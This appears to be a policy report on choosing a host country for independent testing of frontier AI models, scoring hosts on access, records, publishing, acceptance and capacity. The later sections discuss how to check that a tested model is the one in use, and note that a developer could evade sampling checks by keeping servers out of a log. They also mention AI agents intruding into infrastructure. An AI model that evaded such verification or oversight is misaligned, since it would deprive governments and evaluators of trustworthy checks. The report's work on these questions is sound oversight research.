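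The length of access matters because thorough testing takes weeks. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two trying harder to draw out the model's abilities. The most thorough tier takes several weeks and can include experiments that compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. A developer that allows ten days of access in effect rules out that tier. The institute also thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe, so other governments have good reason to treat its reports as evidence rather than certificates.

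All this depends on the goodwill of the developers and of Washington. Granados Hernández quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, as calling its partnership with the US government "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. After September's request to developers, that description seems too favourable. Britain recovered its access in October after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, reports that he said a recent summit with King Charles III had eased the conversations between ministers and technology executives. A smaller country might not have had anything comparable to offer.

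The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that draws up a single set of global standards for frontier AI, and has promised to make this the main subject of the UK's G20 presidency. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* expects friction with Trump, who has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls super intelligence. Britain's membership of Five Eyes helps it in Washington but would make it hard for Chinese officials to see London as a broker. Bradley could still imagine Britain warning China about a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

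A private evaluator in London could hire from a large group of experienced testers, many of them from the institute or Google DeepMind, but it would not inherit the institute's agreements with developers. It would be subject to English defamation law, and its suppliers might have received secret government notices about its data.

### An EU member state

An evaluator in Paris, Dublin or The Hague would be well placed to be appointed as one of the European Commission's experts. Without that appointment, it would have no more right to see a model than an evaluator in Zurich, and American export rules would treat both as foreign.

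Germany has a long tradition of private inspection to build on. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now check products from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI to have trusted inspectors before its first disaster. But TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. It had reviewed PIP's procedures but not tested the implants, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021. An AI auditor who read only the developer's documents could make the same mistake.

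Staff at an EU evaluator would have better whistleblower protection than staff at a Swiss one, and German courts are lenient with careful product testers. However, an EU evaluator's records would be more exposed to prosecutors in other member states than a Swiss evaluator's would.

Ireland and Austria are EU members that belong to no military alliance, but they take part in the EU's common foreign policy and apply its sanctions. This leaves them little room to stay neutral in a dispute involving the EU. EU officials would presumably accept an Irish evaluator's report, but American developers that dislike the AI Act might suspect the evaluator of working for the regulator.

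### Switzerland's claims

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of AI policy, called Geneva "the natural home for this work" in a speech reported in NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). He pointed to its concentration of international organisations, scientific institutions and diplomatic missions. Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. In 2025 a Swiss diplomat announced 269 million francs to strengthen the city's international role, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). The American and Chinese governments also chose Geneva for their first talks on AI, in May 2024.

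The next large event is the Geneva AI Summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes it as the fifth international summit on AI governance. The government's delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle-physics laboratory CERN until 2025. The event will cost about 6 million francs. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors are not allowed to exert undue influence on it. Governments could use the summit to agree on who should test AI models, if enough of them want to.

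Rösti told reporters in July that Switzerland could give good advice as a neutral mediator, but that the United States would not wait for Swiss recommendations and then follow them. He estimated that the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI capacity. According to cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, he favoured minimal rules from the UN and a system in which the industry certifies companies for good practice. He would regret it if the summit focused on AI's risks. Independent evaluators mostly look for risks, so he may not be enthusiastic about hosting them.

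Switzerland's other asset is Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Swiss universities used it to train an openly published language model called Apertus. Meyer and Anchisi (2025) report that the research programme behind Apertus has more than 20 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 2,300 chips running continuously. Evaluators could do a lot with a small fraction of that, because a single copy of even a very large open model runs on tens of chips.

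### Doubts about Swiss neutrality and computing

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia. The Swiss government maintains that neutrality forbids it to give either side military help but allows economic sanctions. On the same principle, it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, which irritated several Western governments. In August 2022, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying the Swiss were no longer neutral.

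Switzerland's sanctions on Russia would matter a great deal to an evaluator whose findings had to convince Moscow. China seems to have taken a more practical view, since it sent officials to Geneva for talks with the United States on AI in 2024 and on trade in 2025, well after the sanctions began. China has frontier developers and Russia has none of comparable importance, so the sanctions may have damaged Geneva less as a base for AI evaluation than the argument over them suggests. However, China's willingness to hold talks in Geneva doesn't show that it would let evaluators based there inspect its companies, which is a harder thing to agree to.

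Some Swiss commentators think their country should rely less on neutrality. In April 2026, the conference organiser GenAI Zürich and the foundation ICT4Peace gathered advice for the government's AI summit planners. Their report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), summarises a round table with 42 participants and 52 substantive written submissions. Most participants worked in Switzerland, so their praise for the country is unsurprising, and the organisers caution that this was not a representative survey. Neutrality was among the strengths named most often, but some respondents called it a diplomatic posture. They argued that the country's deeper asset is "structural credibility", meaning the trust that durable institutions earn. Their examples were the financial regulator FINMA, the central bank, and a federal system that leaves decisions to local governments where possible.

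Distinguishing a country's neutrality from the credibility of its institutions helps in choosing a host. A government can announce or abandon neutrality in a day, and foreign governments decide for themselves whether to believe it. Institutions build credibility over time through decisions outsiders can examine, such as a regulator's action against a powerful local company or a court's ruling against the state. An evaluator fighting an injunction or a demand for its files would get more help from a court with that kind of record than from its host's foreign policy. A country doesn't have to be neutral to have such courts, which is partly why London is a popular place for arbitration.

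FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, is an awkward example of a credible institution. Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 after years under its supervision, and as part of the rescue FINMA ordered the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of its bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss federal court found that the write-off had no legal basis, and FINMA appealed. The affair hurt FINMA's reputation, but an evaluator might be reassured that a Swiss court was willing to rule against the state over so much money. The Crypto AG affair, in which Swiss intelligence kept what it knew from its own government, is less reassuring.

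One respondent argued that Switzerland should actively engage China, because a neutral convener is credible only if it reaches both sides. Likewise, if an evaluator in Geneva had contracts only with Californian companies, its location would not convince anyone in Beijing that it was neutral.

Respondents also complained that Switzerland lacks production-grade AI computing certified for private or regulated work. A university team can test an open model on Alps, a research machine, but a developer is unlikely to put secret weights on a system that hundreds of academics share. Some of the companies that took part, including Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, sell AI computing and would benefit if Switzerland bought more of it. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace did not name who made which comment, so it is unclear whether the complaint came from them. The gap still matters for an evaluator that wants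 to hold a closed model in Switzerland, but hardly at all for one that only sends questions to a developer's server in America.

### Singapore

Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in May 2024, and it was a founding member of the international network of such institutes. In 2025 it led an exercise in which institutes from several countries tested the same already public models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and it co-led the network's test of AI agents with Britain. This experience with joint testing is useful for agreeing on methods, but it doesn't show whether a developer would send Singapore an unreleased model.

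Singapore has also been good at bringing together American and Chinese researchers. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their document, the Singapore Consensus, covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. Few other cities could have assembled that group. However, the participants were agreeing on what to study, and none of them had to show a rival anything secret.

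Singapore is unusually exposed to both China and the United States. China is its largest trading partner, while the United States is its largest foreign investor and uses its naval and air bases. The American chip rule of November 2026 puts local evaluators at a disadvantage to the branches of American firms. China has also put pressure on Singapore. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters there in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry announced that it would investigate whether the deal complied with China's export-control rules. Moving to Singapore did not shield Manus from Chinese scrutiny, and being based there might not shield an evaluator with Chinese staff.

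Freedom to publish is weaker in Singapore than in the other four countries. Under a 2019 law on online falsehoods, ministers can order someone to post a correction or take a statement down, and the person can challenge the order in court only afterwards. Ministers would have little reason to use this power against a report on a Californian model, but they might have more reason to use it against a report that criticised a system used by Singapore's own government. Police can also demand access to computers and encryption keys during a criminal investigation. Singapore has no general ban, like the one in Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, on giving evidence to foreign authorities.

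### An organisation with its own immunities

An international organisation with a headquarters agreement could have the best protection for its records and little risk from lawsuits over its reports. It would also give readers in many countries some say in its work through their governments, which none of the five countries can offer.

A new treaty body would start with no access to models, and governments could take a long time to agree to grant any. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force. Member states could also keep most of the new body's reports from the public, as they do with reports from the OPCW, which implements that convention.

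### Proposals for an international or neutral body

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked developers for mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed it.

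The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the call's signatories. They may not oppose it, and it remains open for signature. But the United States and China are home to nearly all the developers such an institution would have to examine. The call also does not define the thresholds or create an agency, so nobody yet knows what terms its supporters would accept in negotiations.

Three weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower role. It would set standards for containing AI models that are skilled at hacking, and keep a register of serious incidents that should eventually become public. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside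 networks at first, under independent oversight.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports his view that the recent incidents came mainly from engineering mistakes and did not point to an existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but inspectors are often good at finding engineering mistakes, so his objection counts more against the letter's tone than against its register of incidents. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. That may be true for models on sale in Europe, but the Act wouldn't help Kenya or Australia.

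At the start of October, members of every group in the Swiss parliament pressed the government to put the global risks of AI at the centre of the summit (Schurter, 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). Their motions would have Switzerland work at the summit for common minimum standards on extreme risks, and support an international network that provides independent evaluation and verification. In November the government opposed a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared part of that motion's aim (Inside IT, 2026, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*). It was ready to accept the cross-party motions but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The lower house votes on those motions next.

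*Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) is the clearest 2026 proposal for evaluating AI from a neutral country. In this column, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, argues that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity should become for AI what the Spiez laboratory is for chemical and biological agents, an independent tester whose findings are accepted internationally. His comparison leaves out the OPCW, which grades Spiez and sends it samples, whereas the cybersecurity institute would have to ask developers for models. American developers might need an export licence to provide them.

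Most of the industry's leaders have preferred a body based in the United States. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Developers would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass its tests to sell in the American market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Sam Altman had also called for a US-led international forum.

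Critics quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* worry that Hassabis's plan would still let Washington switch models off, and more smoothly than in June. The plan would also cover Chinese models, but it doesn't explain how an American body could make their developers submit them. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from wide access to models, so he might not see the point of such a body. A foreign government that distrusted American testers in September would have the same reasons to distrust this body.

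### Staff, computing power and cost

Visa rules and prices change often, so the table gives only the features most likely to affect an evaluator's plans.

| Host | Staff and visas | Computing power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Largest pool of experts, many of them working for developers; in September 2025 the government imposed a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas, initially for a year | Plentiful, mostly private | High salaries, because developers compete for the same people; little travel |
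| United Kingdom | Strong pool around the institute, DeepMind and the universities; employers must sponsor most foreign staff | Commercial data centres; a public research machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips | Below San Francisco for salaries; frequent travel to California |
| EU member state | Citizens of all 27 countries can work without a visa | JUPITER, a public research machine in Germany with about 24,000 AI chips; commercial data centres | Varies widely by city |
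| Switzerland | Excellent technical universities; EU citizens can move there easily, but annual quotas limit most others | Alps for research; little certified capacity for secret work, according to respondents in April | Among the highest salaries in Europe |
| Singapore | Small local pool; work passes depend on salary and qualifications | Modern data centres; American licences for many chip purchases | High rents; long flights to California |
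| International organisation | Members' citizens, usually with some balance between countries; the host admits them | Whatever members or developers provide | Shared among governments; slow to set up |

Computing power is the easiest of these factors to overrate, because an evaluator that tests models remotely needs little more than laptops and secure storage. An evaluator that examines open models, or trains its own models for comparison, needs far more and might reasonably choose a country for its public supercomputers, if their operators accept its projects.

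A neutral evaluator needs staff who understand frontier models and whom several governments will trust, and such people are hard to replace. An American engineer in Geneva may be very good at the work without making the evaluator look more independent of Washington. A Chinese colleague could reassure Beijing but then lose access to the model because of an American order. Swiss work-permit quotas and American visa fees make mixed teams more expensive to assemble.

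Salaries probably account for most of an evaluator's costs, so moving 30 people from Berkeley to Zurich would save little. It could even cost more, since auditors would still have to spend months in California and the evaluator would need lawyers in both countries.

If governments funded an international organisation to evaluate models according to the UN's scale of contributions, the United States would pay 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. Both have paid their UN dues late in recent years, and both would be paying for inspections of their own companies.

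## Making the choice: three worked cases

No host country is best at everything, so the parties to an evaluation have to decide which strengths matter most for the report they want. They can do this in five steps:

1. Name the people who must trust the result, such as voters, a regulator or a rival government.
2. Strike out every location that fails a legal requirement or that one of those readers would refuse outright.
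3. Score the remaining locations.
4. Change the weights, and any doubtful scores, until a different location wins.
5. Agree what happens if the evaluator loses access to the model partway through.

The parties should rule out unworkable locations before scoring the rest. Otherwise, a country with excellent courts and universities could get the highest score even if the law kept the model out of it.

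### Criteria and scores

Five criteria cover most of what matters: lawful access to the model, protection of records, freedom to publish, acceptance by the intended readers, and practical capacity (staff, computing power and cost). The parties weight the criteria by dividing 100 points among them. Each location gets a score from 0 to 3 on each criterion. A 0 rules the location out, 1 means a serious obstacle, 2 means things should work despite some weaknesses, and 3 means no serious obstacle. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives a total of up to 300.

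Acceptance depends on the reader, but the other four scores depend mainly on the country. For a private evaluator testing a closed American model, they might look like this:

| Host | Lawful access | Records | Publishing | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EU member state | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

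These scores are judgements, and a well-informed person could score any of them a point higher or lower. Britain gets a 2 for access because it persuaded Washington to restore British testers' access in October. The scale is also too coarse to show that files in Switzerland are somewhat safer than files in France.

### An American model and an American public

In the first case, a nonprofit wants to test an unreleased American model for hacking ability and tell the American public what it finds. No existing law rules out any of the five hosts, although a new export order could. Lawful access gets a weight of 35, because the nonprofit can't write a report without access to the model. Publishing gets 25, and acceptance and capacity get 15 each. Records get only 10, because the developer has its own copy of the transcripts.

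There is little evidence on whether Americans trust foreign evaluators more or less than their own, so every host gets a 2 for acceptance. The American total is (35 × 3) + (10 × 1) + (25 × 3) + (15 × 2) + (15 × 3) = 265.

| Host | Access × 35 | Records × 10 | Publishing × 25 | Acceptance × 15 | Capacity × 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 105 | 10 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 265 |
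| United Kingdom | 70 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 190 |
| EU member state | 35 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 165 |
| Singapore | 35 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Switzerland | 35 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 125 |

Britain doesn't beat the United States on any criterion, so no change of weights could put it ahead. An EU member state beats the United States only on records. If the parties raise the weight of records and shrink the other four in proportion, the two tie at 182.5 when records reach a weight of 55. Anyone who cared that much about secrecy would probably want a confidential audit instead of a public report.

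The nonprofit should therefore stay in the United States and focus its negotiations on the redaction clause, which could easily matter more to American readers than any difference between the countries in the table.

### The same model for the AI Office

Now suppose the evaluation is for the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can compel evaluations of models on the European market, but probably not of unreleased models. Until release, the AI Office would depend on the developer's consent. An evaluator's past contracts with developers may also count against it, wherever it is based.

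Acceptance now deserves as much weight as access, so each gets 30. Records and capacity get 15 each. Publishing gets 10 because experts appointed by the Commission have no right to publish in any case. An evaluator in an EU state gets a 3 for acceptance. An American evaluator gets a 2 because METR, in California, already has a contract with the AI Office. British and Swiss evaluators also get a 2. Singapore is left out because it would add distance without any obvious advantage.

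| Host | Access × 30 | Records × 15 | Publishing × 10 | Acceptance × 30 | Capacity × 15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 240 |
| EU member state | 30 | 30 | 20 | 90 | 30 | 200 |
| United Kingdom | 60 | 15 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 185 |
| Switzerland | 30 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 15 | 145 |

The EU state overtakes the United States if acceptance has a weight above 50. But this threshold depends heavily on a guess about how European officials would score an American evaluator. They may remember that the White House asked developers in September to let American testers go first. If that led them to give a score of 1, the American total would fall to 210, and the EU state would win at any acceptance weight above about 33, barely more than the 30 assumed here.

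It would be quicker for the parties to ask the AI Office in writing whether it would rely on an American evaluator's report than to argue about such weights. If it would not, they should choose an evaluator in the EU and have the developer apply for any American licence well before testing starts.

### One evaluation for American and Chinese developers

In the hardest case, an American and a Chinese developer must both accept the same evaluation. Neither would want to show its secrets to an evaluator within the other government's reach, so the United States and China are out. Britain probably is too, because Chinese officials would have trouble trusting a member of the Five Eyes intelligence network.

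Evaluators in other countries would still need written permission from both governments. The American developer might need an export licence naming the evaluator and its foreign staff, and the Chinese developer might need approval to send technology or data abroad. If either government refuses, every location scores 0 for access and the procedure stops. Published weights would remove part of the problem, but if only the Chinese model's weights were public, the American developer would bear most of the risk.

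If both governments agreed, the access score would rise to 2 for Switzerland and Singapore. The table also includes an international organisation with its own immunities, scored as if governments had already created it. The weights are 40 for acceptance, 30 for access, 15 for records, 10 for capacity and 5 for publishing.

| Host | Access × 30 | Records × 15 | Publishing × 5 | Acceptance × 40 | Capacity × 10 | Total |
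|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organisation | 60 | 45 | 5 | 120 | 10 | 240 |
| Switzerland | 60 | 30 | 5 | 80 | 10 | 185 |
| Singapore | 60 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 20 | 180 |

No such organisation exists, so its capacity today is 0, which rules it out for an evaluation in 2027. Switzerland and Singapore have the same scores except on records and capacity. Switzerland's lead is therefore the difference between those two weights, 15 minus 10, and Singapore would win if capacity had more weight than records. That gap is too small to settle the choice. The two developers could each rank the two cities, or choose one as the base for the staff and the other as the seat for disputes.

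The score of 2 for acceptance is a guess for both countries, because no American and Chinese developers are known to have agreed on a single evaluator. Whether their governments would let them depends largely on talks that have only just started.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments opened a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. They held it under their arrangements for trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They planned the next round for November.

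On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item closest to independent evaluation, but governments can compare testing methods without letting anyone test their companies' models.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) did not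 report what they would contain or when they would apply.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. It is unclear whether that round took place or what came of it. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An evaluator can't yet rely on any of this for access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The dialogue also runs through the trade talks, so it depends on trade relations, and the current truce expires on 10 January 2027.

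A narrower agreement is easier to imagine. In a 2026 Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri argued that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries adopted the same duty, an evaluator in a third country could check whether developers had met it.

The incident channel might create a need for outside evaluators sooner. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A team that both governments trusted could read the developer's logs and report whether anyone had told the agents to break in. METR did related work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, though under tight restrictions and for a single company in its own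 country.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Even if both governments allowed the tests, each would worry that the other's developer had submitted a tamer model than the one it used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how rival states could check for this, assuming a well-resourced government is trying to cheat.

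One method uses secure enclaves on chips, which Scher and Thiergart call trusted execution environments. The evaluators would test the model there, using only code that both sides had approved, and the chip would calculate a short identifier from the model's weights and software. The developer's working servers would later have to produce the same identifier, to show that they were running the model the evaluators had tested.

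Another method is to re-run a sample of a data centre's reported work. Scher and Thiergart discuss this as a way to detect forbidden training, but it could also detect whether a developer had swapped the tested model for another. The developer would log every answer its system gave, and inspectors would pick some at random and run the same questions through the tested model in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the developer had used a different model for one answer in a hundred, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of those answers. The calculation assumes a complete log, a random sample and an exact way to compare answers. A developer could evade the check entirely by keeping some servers out of the log.

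Scher and Thiergart judged most such methods to be years from use. The table gives their estimates from November 2024.

| Method | What it would check | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Possible immediately, if governments admit the inspectors |
| Trusted execution environments | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions likely soon, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by states |
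| Re-running a sample of declared work | Whether a data centre did what it claims | Difficult, because it needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data | Whether the chips could take part in a large training run | Probably possible with minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Whether the chips are doing the declared work | Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips |
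| Chips that report their own location | Whether chips have moved | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | A wide range of claims | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents |

The last row is encouraging because it needs no new hardware. But an engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco would take a serious personal risk by telling foreign inspectors about a secret model.

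Testing through a public interface would not be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that these tests would not reveal systems the public never sees, such as those a state used for cyberattacks or disinformation. They would also reveal little about how the developer had trained the model.

A trusted data centre could be a joint project in a third country, but American policy is making that harder. Besides the November restrictions on chips, Trump has said the United States will not allow its companies to build data centres abroad. Members of Congress also want exported AI chips to report their location, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. That would give Washington information about chips in China and Beijing nothing in return, so Chinese officials might come to see the technology as American surveillance rather than a tool for mutual checks.

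Even perfect hardware would prove only that the evaluators had tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluation is still too young to verify many important properties of AI systems.

### Eighteen days without the model

An evaluator can follow the whole procedure and still lose access. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days. If an order like it interrupted an evaluation planned for 28 days, the damage would depend on when it started:

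| Days tested before the order | Days left after it ends | Total days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 21 | 0 | 21 |

Judging by the UK AI Security Institute's timetable, ten days would be enough for automated tests and little else. Three days at the end might be even less useful than they seem, because the developer may have changed the system in the meantime. Anthropic added a new filter before Fable returned, so any earlier tests of the model's safeguards would have applied to an outdated version of the system.

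A second evaluator in another country would have been little help in June, because the American order treated all foreign organisations alike. An American backup might have done better, but Anthropic cut off Americans too. A backup abroad is more useful against trouble in the host state, such as a court order that blocks the report or police who seize the files.

Staff the order doesn't cover, such as US citizens and lawful permanent residents, might have been able to continue at the developer's office, but only if the developer kept the model running internally and let outsiders use it. A British or Swiss security clearance would not have exempted anyone from the order. This remedy suits an evaluation for the American public, but it would ruin the result in the case with the Chinese developer, because only Americans would have finished the tests.

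An agreed extension is the cheapest remedy and doesn't depend on nationality. If the contract adds a day for each day lost, an evaluator interrupted after the first week still gets its 28 days, but finishes on day 46. The developer should also promise not to release the model before then. If it released the model on day 35, the evaluator would have had only 17 days of access. But an extension doesn't help if the order never ends.

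An evaluator working for the American public or the AI Office should therefore get the extension in its contract and name a few cleared staff as a reserve. For the American and Chinese developers, a fairer rule would stop work on both models whenever either government cut off access to one. Neither side could then gain by having only its rival examined. To discourage governments from using this rule to hide bad results, the evaluator should be free to publish when the interruption happened and which government caused it.

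### Splitting the work between countries

The parties don't have to do everything in one place. An American nonprofit could test the model at the developer's office in San Francisco, a Swiss foundation could keep the interview notes in Geneva, and the contract could send disputes to arbitration seated in London.

Giving a split like this each country's best score overrates it. The score for records should be the lowest among the places where somebody can open them, because a government needs only one copy of a file. The score for publishing should be that of the country where the organisation issuing the report is based, because a court there can most easily block the report. The access score depends on who does the testing. The capacity score should usually fall by a point, because two organisations need more lawyers, meetings and secure connections than one.

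By those rules, the San Francisco and Geneva split scores slightly lower than the nonprofit would alone in the first case. If the Americans gave up all access to the stored notes, the records score could rise from 1 to 2, adding 10 points, though the developer would still have its own transcripts. The drop in capacity from 3 to 2 would subtract 15 points, so the total would fall from 265 to 260. The seat in London would not affect the score because it would govern only disputes between the parties.

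For the AI Office, a European organisation could hold the contract and write the report while an American partner tested the model. This partnership would score 3 for access, 1 for records because the Americans could still open the files, 2 for publishing, 3 for acceptance and 2 for capacity. Its total would be 245 points, against 240 for an American evaluator alone, which is too small a gain to justify the trouble. But if European officials gave the American evaluator only a 1, its total would be 210, and the partnership would be clearly better.

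An evaluation of an American and a Chinese model probably has to be split between countries. A joint team could test each model in its home country, so that no weights crossed a border. Each developer would choose one expert, and the two experts would choose a leader. Each government would still have to admit the other side's expert. The team would send only agreed measurements and short codes identifying the transcripts to an archive in Geneva, and disputes could go to arbitrators in Singapore. Raw notes on the Chinese model might have to stay in China unless the authorities approved their export, and American officials might impose similar limits. The archive would then hold enough to show whether somebody had altered a result, but not enough for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

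### Signs that a location is failing

The parties should score the location again at least once a year, and whenever a government or developer changes the terms. They should also write down in advance which events would make them move the work. Several signs should worry them:

- Developers release new models to organisations in their home state first, or start asking the evaluator to wait until government testers have finished.
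- Licences take longer to arrive than the tests take to run.
- The evaluator has to take people off projects because of their nationality, until the team no longer includes anyone whom a sceptical reader would trust.
- Companies that store or carry the evaluator's files leave the host state, or can no longer promise to report government demands.
- Redactions grow, the reasons for them get vaguer, or the developer keeps missing its deadlines for approving text.
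- A minister or official asks to see findings before publication, even informally.
- Most of the evaluator's money, computing power or models comes to depend on one country.
- The readers for whom the parties chose the location commission their own tests, or stop citing the reports.
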